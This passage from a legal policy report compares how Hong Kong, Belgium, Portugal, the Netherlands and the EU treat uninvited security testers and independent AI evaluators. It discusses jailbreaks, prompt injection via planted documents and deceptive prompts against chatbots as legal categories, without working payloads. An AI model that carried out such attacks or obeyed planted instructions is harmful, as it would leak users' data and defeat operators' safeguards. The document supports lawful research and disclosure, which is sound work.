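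A jailbreak that touches no customer's data is harder to classify. The interference offence would keep wording from the existing law that covers making a computer function other than as its owner set it up to, even if this impairs nothing. A prosecutor could argue that a jailbreak does this, and the tester could reply that the chatbot was answering an authorised user as its design allowed. Derek Chan, the barrister who chairs the sub-committee, told reporters that AI was a broad subject needing separate consideration, though people who used AI to commit any of the proposed offences would still be liable, as 萧 reports.

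### Whether the research defence makes accreditation unnecessary

An uninvited tester who only accesses a system, records the method and shares the result can plausibly call the work research, since most such testing aims to find out whether a system has a flaw. But the Commission says that only accredited practitioners should gain unauthorised access for cybersecurity purposes. A court that gave this weight might accept a survey of a thousand chatbots as research but reject a search for one flaw in one company's product, especially if the tester hoped for a bounty. The Commission does not say where research ends and security work begins, so an unaccredited tester would have to guess whether a test counts as research.

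Accreditation matters much more for interference. The Commission gave researchers no defence there because it found it "inconceivable" that genuine research would require interference with data or a system. This seems wrong, because a researcher checking whether an AI assistant obeys hidden instructions may have to place a document in the files it reads, which adds data to the system. Even the Commission's own example, someone counting unprotected computers, could involve interference. The count would probably require a scan, and the Commission discusses security scans under the interference offence, where it protects only accredited practitioners. Light scanning might pass as normal internet traffic, which the Commission would continue to allow, but a scan that overloaded an old machine might not.

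A better argument for the same distinction is that changing data on a live system can hurt people who have nothing to do with the test, so the law could reasonably require more of those who change data than of those who only view it. Accreditation would then be a condition for the riskiest work, and careful amateurs could still do the rest. The Commission did not make this argument, and under it a university researcher with a legitimate reason to alter test data would still need either accreditation or the owner's permission.

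Two general defences that do not require accreditation would fill part of the gap. The first applies to both access and interference. Like CyberUp's draft for Britain, it covers people who reasonably believed that the owner had consented or would have consented. It would therefore give researchers little protection against an insurer whose terms prohibited testing. It is also stricter than Hong Kong's current law on remote access, under which the belief need not be reasonable.

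The second is "reasonable excuse", which the Commission deliberately left undefined so that courts could deal with unforeseen cases. This makes the defence hard for a tester to rely on in advance. Cheng reports in the *South China Morning Post* that the Commission rejected a separate public-interest defence. Chan said a defendant could still try to persuade a court that acting in the public interest was a reasonable excuse, but warned that this would not be easy.

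### The government's response

The government has not acted on the defences. The Security Bureau welcomed the Commission's report on the day it was published and promised a thorough study (Hong Kong Government, *Government welcomes publication of report on Cyber-dependent Crimes by LRC*, 2026). The bureau also said it was aiming for more comprehensive legislation that would take account of the sub-committee's continuing work on other kinds of cybercrime, so the legislation may take a long time.

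By September the sub-committee had moved on to crimes such as online fraud and the use of deepfakes. The Standard's *Govt to combat use of AI in criminal activities* (2026) describes the government's plans in that area but mentions no bill based on the January report.

At the end of November the government announced 18 cybersecurity measures in response to a series of data breaches. *Cybersecurity measures rolled out* (2026) lists AI-powered scans of government systems, changes to privacy law and a programme, due in the first half of 2027, offering cybersecurity certification to local organisations. The list does not include accreditation for individual practitioners or either of the Commission's defences for testers.

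## Belgium, Portugal and the Netherlands: protection for anyone who follows set rules

In Belgium and Portugal, anyone looking for security flaws may enter a computer without its owner's permission, as long as they follow rules on testing and reporting. Neither country requires a credential. The Netherlands has no such law, but its courts ask three questions about what the tester did. Dutch prosecutors have adopted the same questions, and a volunteer institute has written them into its code of conduct.

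### Belgium's two laws

Until 2023, testers in Belgium could face criminal charges even if they only wanted to help. The first reform, which took effect on 15 February that year, covered any person or organisation, including employees of the organisation under test, according to DLA Piper's *Ethical hacking is now allowed under Belgian law* (2023). It protected testers even without the organisation's consent, according to Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025).

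Testers had to act without intent to defraud or cause harm, and do only what was necessary and proportionate to find the flaw. They had to report the flaw quickly to the system's owner and to the national agency, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium. They could not publish it without the Centre's permission.

A law of 26 April 2024 replaced these rules and implemented NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive that requires each member state to have an office for receiving reports of flaws. The new law kept the four conditions but protected testers from fewer charges. It replaced the general exemption of 2023 with a list of covered offences, according to Chambers and Partners. The list includes unauthorised access, interference with data, interception of communications and breach of professional secrecy. The law applies to flaws in any digital product or service, even if NIS2 does not regulate the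 owner, according to Mondaq's *Protecting ethical hackers under Belgian law*.

The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium explains the conditions in guidance last updated in August 2025. Depending on the circumstances, a proportionate test may involve entering a system, copying data or changing it. Belgian testers can therefore go far enough to prove a flaw, but they must stop once a small test has proved it. The British plan would make testers stop after a scan. The Belgian guidance usually rules out malicious software, attacks that overload a service, phishing and other deception, password theft and the deletion of data.

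Testers must not ask for money unless the owner agreed to pay beforehand, for example through a bug bounty. The Centre suggests that testers make themselves known to the owner during the test, where possible, by labelling the requests they send. It presents this as a way to show good intentions, so a tester who omits the label does not automatically lose protection.

Researchers need a written agreement before testing some targets, including the intelligence services, the police, the Ministry of Defence, the judicial authorities, major nuclear sites and the Centre itself.

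The Centre reviews whether a tester met the conditions, sometimes with prosecutors, but only the judicial authorities can make the final decision. Even a careful tester therefore can't get a binding assurance from the agency that receives the report.

### One report through the Belgian timetable

Suppose an online pharmacy in Ghent runs a chatbot on servers in Belgium that can look up customers' orders. On Tuesday 1 September 2026, a self-taught tester finds a prompt that makes the chatbot show what looks like another customer's order. The chatbot may have invented the order, so the tester asks a friend to buy something unusual from the pharmacy and agree to the test. At 4 p.m. the chatbot shows the friend's order.

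| Date | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 1 September, 4 p.m. | Confirms the flaw, saves the prompts and a log, and stops testing |
| By Wednesday 2 September, 4 p.m. | Sends the pharmacy and the Centre a short notification that identifies the system and describes the flaw |
| By Friday 4 September, 4 p.m. | Sends both a full notification, with the steps to reproduce the flaw, the configuration and the tools used |
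| Thursday 1 October | Formally asks the Centre for permission to publish |
| Wednesday 30 December | If the Centre has not decided within 90 days of the request, may assume that it does not object |

The two reporting deadlines are 24 and 72 hours after the tester discovers a flaw. A tester who misses either one loses legal protection, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium. This is harsh on an amateur who finds a flaw by chance and learns about the rules a week later.

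The starting time is also open to argument. The Centre counts from when the tester should reasonably have known about a potential flaw, after a reasonable period of investigation. A prosecutor could say this was when the first order appeared, not when the friend's did. The problem is worse with AI systems, because a model may leak a real record in one attempt and make one up in the next. The Centre recommends keeping logs, which would help the tester show why confirming the flaw took longer.

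The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Simplified Vulnerability Notification Form* (2024) asks for the tester's name, address and identity card number, but not qualifications. Under the Centre's guidance, people may report anonymously, and the Centre will keep a tester's identity confidential on request if the tester met the conditions. A tester who gives a name is easier to hold accountable, even without a professional title.

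For the second report, the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Complete Vulnerability Notification Form* (2024) asks for enough information to reproduce the problem. The pharmacy can then check the finding itself. The Centre may also check it, but has no duty to test every report.

### Portugal's exemption

Uninvited testers in Portugal used to risk prosecution, because any unauthorised access could count as a crime under the 2009 cybercrime law (ECIJA, *Ethical Hackers and Cybercrime*). The government published Decree-Law 125/2025 on 4 December 2025. Like the Belgian law of 2024, it implements NIS2, and one of its articles amends the cybercrime law to protect people who help to find flaws in good faith (HackerOne, *A Safer Future for Security Research*). The decree-law came into force on 3 April 2026, according to *Information Technology 2026* (Portela de Carvalho, Cortés and de Azevedo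 Neves, 2026).

The exemption covers acts that would otherwise be illegal access or interception. Testers must meet all of its conditions:

- Their only purpose must be to find flaws and improve security by disclosing them. They must not have created the flaws themselves, as Cybersecurity Help's *Portugal updates legislation to protect ethical security research* notes.
- They must not act to obtain economic advantage, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*. Ordinary pay for professional work does not count.
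- They must report the flaw immediately to the system's owner and to the national cybersecurity centre, a duty that Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* counts among the law's strict rules.
- They must not disrupt the service or use certain techniques, including denial-of-service attacks, phishing and other social engineering, malicious software and password theft.
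- They must respect data-protection law, keep any data they obtain confidential, and delete it within ten days of the flaw's repair.

"Immediately" is stricter than Belgium's 24 hours, but also vaguer. A tester who spends an evening checking whether a chatbot invented a record could not be sure they had reported in time.

ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) uses the word "solely" to describe the permitted purpose. This causes the same problem as in the American copyright exemption, because an honest tester may also hope to win a client. Belgium forbids testers to exploit a flaw for their own benefit, which is easier to judge than whether they had a second motive.

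The deletion rule protects the people whose data the tester saw, but it also destroys evidence the tester could use if the owner later denies that the flaw exposed real records. The tester's own prompts and a dated log should be enough to describe the method, though they prove less than the records would. Belgium requires deletion within a reasonable time after the report and lets testers keep the data securely for longer if there are legal proceedings.

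### The Dutch prosecutors' three questions

The Dutch national cybersecurity centre says people may not look for flaws in other people's systems without the owner's permission (NCSC-NL, *Finding vulnerabilities in IT systems*). Since 2013, however, the government has encouraged organisations to publish disclosure policies that set rules for testers and promise not to report them to the police if they follow those rules. Horst, Jansen and Scherpenisse (2025) explain in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure en notificatie in het licht van NIS2* that a company might still go to the police, perhaps to protect its reputation. In that case, police and prosecutors will "in principle" not open a criminal investigation if the tester kept to the rules.

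*Jurisprudentie en praktijkvoorbeelden bij de OM-beleidsbrief Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the Dutch prosecution service (Openbaar Ministerie, 2020), gives an example from 2013. Two young researchers found a way to take over a modem that the telecoms company KPN supplied to its customers, and reported it under a pseudonym. KPN immediately said it would not go to the police, invited them to explain the attack at its headquarters, and planned to update the modems before the researchers presented their findings at a conference. KPN did not need to know their qualifications or, at first, their names, because they could show that the attack worked.

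Many organisations have no disclosure policy, and a company that receives an unexpected warning may take it for a threat. Prosecutors therefore have their own policy, set out in a letter of December 2020. It tells them to ask at least three questions:

1. Did the tester act in an important public interest?
2. Was the conduct proportionate, meaning that the tester went no further than necessary?
3. Was there no less intrusive way to achieve the same aim?

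The questions come from court decisions. Courts treat any intrusion without permission as a crime unless special circumstances justify it. They can consider those circumstances only if the defendant has explained what they intended, so a tester who stays silent gives up their best defence.

The politician Henk Krol failed two of the tests in 2013. He had overheard a login code and password for a medical records website belonging to the diagnostic service Diagnostiek voor U. He logged in and looked at several patients' files, then did so again the next day with another person. They printed some records and removed the names. The other person phoned the company that managed the data to report the problem, then immediately phoned a regional broadcaster.

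The court accepted that exposing poor protection of medical data served an important public interest. But it found that one or two files would have been enough to prove the flaw, so looking at more was disproportionate. Krol also had time to raise the problem with the psychiatrist whose login it was, the psychiatrist's employer or the data manager, and to see how they responded. If they had done nothing, going to the broadcaster might have been acceptable. The court therefore held the access unlawful.

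Two later defendants also passed the public-interest test but still lost. One copied a few people's details from a web server by hand, then wrote a script that took the details of 80,000. He told the media anonymously but never the owner. The court said he could have stopped at the first few records and let the owner measure the size of the leak. The other got into the Groene Hart hospital's system, which held data on 496,064 patients, and told a journalist whom he trusted to warn the hospital before publishing. The court accepted his decision to go through a journalist, but he lost because he logged in again after telling the journalist and searched for a celebrity's medical records.

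These decisions give testers useful guidance on how much data to look at, but mostly by showing what went wrong. Horst and colleagues argue that proportionality depends so much on the facts of each case that an inexperienced tester may believe they are acting properly when prosecutors would disagree. They also think this uncertainty leads some people not to report their findings.

The Openbaar Ministerie tells prosecutors to take into account that testers have to make several decisions quickly and may not know the policy. If an investigation shows that a tester followed the policy, prosecutors should normally close the case on the ground that the person should never have been a suspect. This clears the tester's name more fully than closing the case for lack of evidence, but the tester still has to go through an investigation first.

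### The Dutch institute's code of conduct

Volunteers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) scan the internet for flaws and warn the owners of the affected systems. DIVD's *Code of Conduct 2.1* acknowledges that they work "at the edges of what is legally allowed" and adopts the courts' three tests as working rules.

To serve the public interest, the volunteers must not work for financial, political or individual interests. To stay proportionate, they must avoid damaging systems, downloading too much personal data or leaving a way back in. If several methods would work, they must choose the one with the least impact. They may run a harmless version of a known attack to confirm that a flaw exists, which makes their warnings more credible than warnings based only on old version numbers.

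The institute also logs its work, partly in case of a dispute, and publishes a report at the end of each project. During a project, it gives the media and the wider security community only statistics, such as how many systems are vulnerable, without identifying the systems.

Members agree to the rules by contract. DIVD's *Volunteer Agreement* requires each volunteer to sign the code, work with a coach and keep sensitive information confidential, even after leaving. A volunteer who breaks the code loses their DIVD email address, and the code lets the board take other measures, such as revoking their account. DIVD's *Code of Ethics* goes further, allowing the suspension or termination of membership. It also requires members to report breaches and protects those who do from retaliation.

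These penalties are light compared with losing a chartered title. An expelled volunteer can keep testing alone, and prosecutors would ask the same three questions about the work. The volunteer would lose the institute's infrastructure, colleagues and name, which probably help a stranger's warning get a reply. A more serious weakness is that the institute disciplines its own volunteers, and none of these documents provides an independent body to hear outsiders' complaints.

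DIVD says in *Become a volunteer* that the prosecution service and the national cybersecurity centre endorse its approach, and that Dutch case law permits "minor hacks to prevent more damaging ones". This is too confident, because the centre itself advises that uninvited testing is not allowed, and Horst and colleagues describe volunteer researchers as working in a legal grey area. Their judgment carries some weight because Horst is a researcher at DIVD.

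The authorities rely on the institute in practice. When criminals could exploit flaws in Citrix software, which many organisations used for remote access, the national centre lacked the legal power to warn everyone affected, so DIVD warned them. A justice minister later supported a call to examine how to put the institute's work on a firmer footing. But membership gives no legal immunity. The code helps volunteers mainly by making them more likely to have good answers to the three questions and by leaving records that support those answers.

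Outsiders can get much of the same benefit because DIVD invites other researchers to use its code of conduct. The Internet Cleanup Foundation's *Code of conduct* is modelled on DIVD's and lets the foundation bar anyone who breaks the rules from its projects.

### Who decides when a flaw becomes public

Under Dutch disclosure policy, publication normally follows a repair. DIVD may publish earlier if the software's maker is obviously slow and others are likely to find and abuse the flaw. In Belgium, a tester needs the Centre's permission to publish, whether or not the flaw has been repaired. Testers may discuss a type of flaw in general terms, but may not share details that identify the organisation, the system or the method, even with a journalist who promises to wait. The Dutch court accepted the route that the defendant in the hospital case chose, but that route would have broken the Belgian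 rules.

Horst and colleagues argue that this control discourages people from reporting. They cite two critics, Terra and De Vaere, who say a temporary delay has become an unlimited duty of silence. De Vaere wrote that the Centre seemed to grant permission only rarely, which left owners under less pressure to fix serious flaws. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking the finding or looking for the same flaw elsewhere.

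*Reporting vulnerabilities in Belgium* (2025), the summary of a talk at the Dutch hacker camp WHY2025, gives some support for this. The speaker, who helped to start the Dutch disclosure policy, had noticed a flaw in a website. According to the summary, a foreign government then threatened to revoke the speaker's permission to discuss even an abstract class of flaws in public. This is one side's account of a dispute, but if it is accurate, the Centre's assurance about speaking in general terms is less reliable than it looks.

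The 90-day rule weakens the objection. Horst and colleagues do not discuss it, and they last checked their online sources three days before the Centre updated its guidance. Under the rule, a slow agency cannot silence a tester just by not replying. However, the 90 days run from the formal request, not the first report, so a tester who doesn't know to make a request could wait indefinitely. The Centre can also refuse, and its guidance sets no expiry date for a refusal.

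A recent case shows that publication is possible. In early 2026 an independent researcher, Arnott, reported flaws in Nitro software that people use to sign documents with Belgian electronic identity cards. Nitro says it worked closely with the Centre and finished the repairs in July. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that Arnott then presented the findings at the DEF CON conference in August. Nitro had a bug bounty and fixed the problem, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when an owner ignores a warning.

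The Centre has good reasons to delay some publications. It considers how serious the flaw is, whether others could find it, and whether the owner has repaired it. It may also know that a hospital or power company uses the same software. These reasons justify a delay while people fix their systems, but they are less convincing once an owner has had months to act and has chosen not to. The Centre's role is also awkward when the flaw is in a government system, because one public body then decides whether people learn about another's mistake.

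The Centre can allow publication without having confirmed the flaw, so readers still have to judge the finding on the tester's evidence.

### What reporting figures can show

None of the three countries offers a clean comparison of report numbers before and after a new law to suggest whether it encouraged testers. Portugal's exemption came into force only in April 2026, and the Netherlands has never passed an equivalent law. Belgium introduced legal protection and a duty to notify the Centre at the same time. The Centre would now count reports that testers had previously sent only to the company, so the total could rise without anyone doing more testing. A fall could mean either that testers were afraid or that there were fewer flaws to find.

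Belgium's government hacking event in November 2025 attracted 39 professionals and 32 students (Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium, 2025). A scheme for accredited professionals would probably have excluded most of the students. But the organisers had invited people to test selected systems, so the turnout does not show how many would test a system without an invitation, relying on the law for protection.

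Dutch prosecutors said in 2020 that they had never opened a criminal case against a tester who followed an organisation's disclosure policy. Horst and colleagues traced this claim to a ministerial letter that covered only 2013 and 2014. The claim also leaves out anyone deterred by the risk of prosecution.

Tight deadlines for notifying system owners can be hard to meet. In some DIVD investigations, an estimated 41% of notifications in 2023 did not reach the intended recipient. Public contact records have become less reliable since EU data-protection law took effect. A Belgian tester with 24 hours to notify an owner could face the same problem, though a timely report to the Centre would at least be evidence of an honest attempt.

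### Harmful outputs that involve no break-in

All of these rules deal mainly with unauthorised access. The pharmacist who checks a chatbot's dosing advice from her own account, using made-up patients, probably commits none of the offences on the Belgian list, so she has little need of the exemption. She might also struggle to use it, because Belgian law defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a digital product or service that "can be exploited by a cyber threat", and bad dosing advice can harm a child without anyone exploiting it. A jailbreak fits the definition better, because a malicious user can take advantage of it, and a prompt injection that leaks customers' records fits easily.

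The Belgian procedure covers products and systems located in Belgium, so a chatbot that runs entirely on American servers would probably fall outside it, even if most of its users were Belgian.

The pharmacist is more likely to lose her account or receive a complaint about breach of contract than to be prosecuted. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium says its procedure can give protection under civil as well as criminal law, and lists breach of a contractual duty of confidentiality among the acts that may be proportionate. It does not mention a chatbot's ordinary terms of use, and the procedure does not require a company to keep a tester's account open. The procedure is voluntary, and she might be better off without it, because she would have to accept the Centre's control over publication in return for protection from charges she was unlikely to face.

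Portugal's exemption similarly lifts the punishment for illegal access and interception. Its ban on social engineering could cause confusion, since many jailbreaks work by lying to the model. Social engineering normally means deceiving people, so a deceptive prompt should be allowed. But a tester who emails a hidden instruction to a company's AI assistant might also deceive an employee who opens the message.

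The Dutch questions are easier to apply to AI because they do not depend on a definition of vulnerability. If a test of a medical chatbot broke the law, a court could ask whether the test served an important public interest. Exposing dangerous advice about children's medicine should meet that standard as easily as exposing leaked patient files did. A company deciding whether to close an account does not have to consider these questions.

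Some outputs are illegal in themselves. The Belgian list does not include offences involving child sexual abuse material, so the exemption would not protect a tester who got a model to produce it, even if the tester reported the result to the Centre within an hour.

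## The European Union: independent AI evaluators and vetted researchers

The Belgian and Portuguese laws protect people who look for flaws without first asking permission, while two EU instruments cover outsiders who need a company to give them access. Under a code of practice published in July 2025, developers of the most advanced AI models promise to give independent evaluators access and not to retaliate against them, but the developers choose the evaluators. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, regulators decide which researchers may see the internal data of large online platforms. The article governs platform data and does not permit anyone to attack an AI model, so it is only an analogy for AI testing.

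### What the code promises evaluators

The code gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers of these models must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

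Before releasing a model, a developer must test it in-house and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. The developer can skip the outside test if the model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe. It can also skip the test if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

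After release, the developer must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Evaluators must also get the version with the fewest safeguards. That version may answer questions the public version refuses, so evaluators can measure what the model can do as well as how reliably it refuses. Models that are no riskier than a safe model are again exempt.

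Developers must publish their criteria for judging applications for this access, which may be stricter for the version with few safeguards. This improves on the access programmes that Longpre and colleagues criticised in 2024. But the chapter does not define an "adequate" number or require developers to answer applicants or hear appeals.

The developer also promises not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators for testing or for publishing what they find. This covers both lawsuits and account suspensions, the two things that Longpre and colleagues asked companies to give up. Evaluators keep the protection if they meet five conditions:

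- They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the developer has expressly allowed it.
- They do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what they need, do not pass it on, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
- They do not intentionally use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety and security.
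- They do not use findings to threaten the developer, its users or other companies that work with the model. Disclosure under a policy and timetable agreed beforehand does not count as a threat.
- They follow the developer's published disclosure procedure. The procedure may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary".

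All five concern conduct, and three apply only to intentional acts, so an evaluator whose automated test accidentally slows the service would keep the protection. The limit on delay is about six weeks, shorter than the 90 days common in security research. Anthropic has signed the code, but its public disclosure policy has no such limit, so it needs a different procedure for these evaluators.

The chapter's example of an exception to the time limit is a disclosure that would materially increase the systemic risk. This clearly covers a working method for getting weapon-making instructions out of a model. It is harder to apply to a finding that a developer's safeguards are weaker than it claimed, because publishing the finding could both embarrass the developer and encourage attackers. The developer would first judge whether the exception applies, and the chapter names no independent person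 to review that judgement.

The chapter also allows developers to look at the results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it bars them from training models on the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without express permission. A developer that trained on the test questions could produce a model that passed the test without being any safer, so the training ban helps keep later findings credible.

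### Who counts as an independent evaluator

The promise not to retaliate appears in the passage on access after release. On the most natural reading, it protects only the evaluators whom the developer has selected under that passage. The rules on testing before release do not repeat it, so evaluators who test before release would be wise to get the same promise in their contracts.

The pharmacist who tests a chatbot's dosing advice would meet the definition of independence, which includes individuals. But she would have no clear claim to protection unless the developer had accepted her application. The developer could also argue that dosing errors are not a systemic risk. They are not among the four named risks, although under the chapter developers should also consider risks to public health.

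An evaluator the developer has selected once may also want to be selected again. Closing the evaluator's account over a critical report would be technical retaliation. Rejecting the evaluator's next application might be retaliation too, but the evaluator would struggle to prove it, especially if the published criteria were vague.

Evaluators count as independent only if they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and are free to reach their own conclusions. A company that earns most of its income from one developer would probably fail this test when evaluating that developer's models. It is less clear whether a single paid contract creates dependence.

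The chapter gives three examples of suitable qualifications for people on evaluation teams, and any one of them can be enough:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk
- having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

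A self-taught tester could meet these standards. Outside evaluators who test before release also need significant expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models, and procedures for keeping information secure. If they need access to commercial secrets, they must agree to protect them. Someone working alone may find the security procedures a bigger obstacle than the expertise. The chapter sets no minimum qualifications for access after release and leaves the criteria to each developer.

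These requirements may become more exact. In June 2026, the AI Office, which supervises these models, sought experts for a workshop on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission build ‘network of evaluators’*, reported that the Commission might use its network of evaluators to draw up a shortlist of "qualified" reviewers. A shortlist would make it harder for a developer to pick a lenient evaluator, but new evaluators would depend on the Commission to add them.

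A developer must explain its choice of evaluator in its model report to the AI Office. It must attach any available reports by the outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality duties allow, and let the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. The regulator can then read criticism in the evaluator's own words. The chapter also requires evaluations to be reproducible and treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most of them. These provisions add more to a finding's credibility than an evaluator's PhD does.

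### How binding the code is

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, have confirmed that signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. The Commission lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the part that matters to evaluators. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta has not signed either.

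A developer that does not sign must still obey the AI Act. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, but does not forbid retaliation against outside testers. Meta could therefore try to show that it had met its legal duties without promising not to retaliate.

The AI Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If a signatory suspended an evaluator for publishing a critical report, the AI Office could question whether the company was still complying, which gives the promise more weight than an ordinary company policy. But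 the chapter doesn't set up a complaints procedure for evaluators or give them a right to regain access, so a wronged evaluator would depend on the AI Office to act.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Their authority comes from the act, so they do not need a developer to select them.

### Vetting under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 lets vetted researchers study the risks these services pose to society, using data that the public cannot see. This data can include personalised recommendation histories and internal documents, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre.

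Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Ireland's media regulator, summarises what each applicant has to show:

- affiliation with a research organisation
- independence from commercial interests
- disclosure of who is funding the research
- the ability to keep the data secure and confidential, with a description of the safeguards
- a need for the requested data and period of access that is proportionate to the research
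- a plan to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures taken against them
- a commitment to publish the results free of charge within a reasonable time

Affiliation is a status condition, but people other than professors can meet it. The act takes its definition of a research organisation from the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which includes non-profit research institutes as well as universities. The directive also mentions hospitals that carry out research, so the pharmacist might qualify if she worked at one.

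Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that handles applications. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment, or directly to the one in the country where the platform is established. The coordinator in the platform's country makes the final decision in either case. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most applications because most of the large platforms are established there.

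If the coordinator approves an application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform can ask for changes, and the dispute may go to mediation, but the platform cannot reject a researcher merely because it expects an unflattering result. The coordinator can withdraw access at any time after granting it, according to Mondaq. AI developers have more control under the code of practice than platforms do, because they write and apply the selection criteria.

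### Almost a year without an approval

Coordinators began assessing the first applications on 29 October 2025, according to Medienrat (2025), the media regulator for Belgium's German-speaking community. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a conference talk in which Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said they had not approved any by mid-September 2026. This is a secondhand report rather than an official count, but GESIS advises applicants and is well placed to know.

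According to Bruns, coordinators ask several rounds of questions before they consider approval. A researcher who wants to compare platforms must apply separately for each one and meet international standards for information security. Researchers must also work out what data a platform holds before they can ask for it, and the data catalogues that platforms must publish have so far been superficial.

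The lack of approvals shows that advance vetting can delay research for most of a year, even when the body doing the vetting has no stake in the findings. Such a delay would hurt AI testing more than research into long-term trends on social media, because a developer may have replaced the model before the test begins. The lack of approvals does not prove that the conditions are too strict, since the procedure was new, the data can be very personal, and some applications may have been poor.

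### The lighter route to public data

Researchers who need only public data, such as posts that anyone can read, can use Article 40(12). They don't need to belong to a research organisation, so the staff of a campaign group can qualify. They must still be independent of commercial interests, declare their funding and keep the data secure.

These researchers apply directly to the platform, which decides whether they meet the conditions. The Weizenbaum Institute found that in the first year researchers met inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor-quality data. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) cites a tracker of applications to X, which shows that the company gave no researcher direct access. X rejected some applicants outright and sent others repeated sets of questions. The tracker covers only people who chose to share their correspondence, so it may overrepresent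 those with complaints.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for making public data unduly difficult for researchers to get. In July 2026 the Commission accepted three commitments from X. The company must state in its terms of service that eligible researchers are not contractually barred from scraping (automatically copying) public data, stop rejecting eligible researchers in error, and provide free access to its data feed in generous volumes. Samuel calls this a victory but warns that the Commission has not explained how the new vetting will work.

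The change to X's terms is an encouraging precedent for AI testers because a regulator used its powers to get a company to lift a contractual ban on research. Under the code of practice, by contrast, OpenAI can keep its ban on "unsolicited safety testing", since the evaluators it selects are invited.

The experience with X also suggests that easy entry conditions do little to help researchers if the company under study decides who meets them. A developer could publish generous criteria for evaluators and still question applicants until they gave up.

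### ChatGPT and Article 40

Article 40 will soon apply directly to one AI product, ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter duties (Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*). These duties, including data access, will apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

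A researcher at a university hospital might then ask for records of what ChatGPT told people who searched for children's medicine doses. OpenAI must assess risks to users' physical well-being, so the request could fit the purpose of Article 40. The records might show how often users receive a wrong dose, which the pharmacist cannot learn from her own account.

However, access to data would not give the researcher permission to jailbreak ChatGPT, nor would it stop OpenAI from closing an account used for such tests. The researcher also might not be able to see answers that ChatGPT gave without searching the web. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* warns that the new duties do not correspond neatly to the AI Act, so a researcher who wanted to study both the records and the model might need a regulator's approval for the records and OpenAI's for the model.

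### Who is left out, and what vetting achieves

| Person or organisation | Evaluator under the code | Non-public platform data | Public platform data |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researcher in the EU | Possible, if the developer selects them | Can apply | Can apply |
| University researcher outside the EU | Possible, if selected | Can apply | Can apply |
| Commercial AI testing company | Possible, if independent of the developer and selected | Excluded | Probably excluded |
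| Journalist at a commercial newspaper | Possible in principle, but needs to meet the developer's criteria | Excluded without a research affiliation | Doubtful, because of the newspaper's commercial interests |
| Researcher with no employer | Possible in principle, but may lack the required security procedures | Excluded | Can apply |

Neither instrument has a nationality condition like the one in Britain's plan. The code is formally open to more kinds of people, but each developer can narrow eligibility through its own criteria. Article 40 excludes more people outright, including commercial testers with useful skills, but someone other than the company decides on eligible researchers' applications.

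Vetting under Article 40 makes researchers more accountable. The regulator knows who they are, who pays them and what they plan to do, and it can cut off their access if they mishandle the data. Their institution has a reputation to protect. Publishing the results free of charge lets other people criticise the work, though they may not be able to check it without the same data.

An evaluator who breaks the code's conditions loses the promise of protection, and the developer can presumably end their access. The chapter neither names an independent body to decide whether a breach took place nor gives the developer sole discretion, so the two sides could disagree with no obvious way to settle the dispute except through a court or the AI Office.

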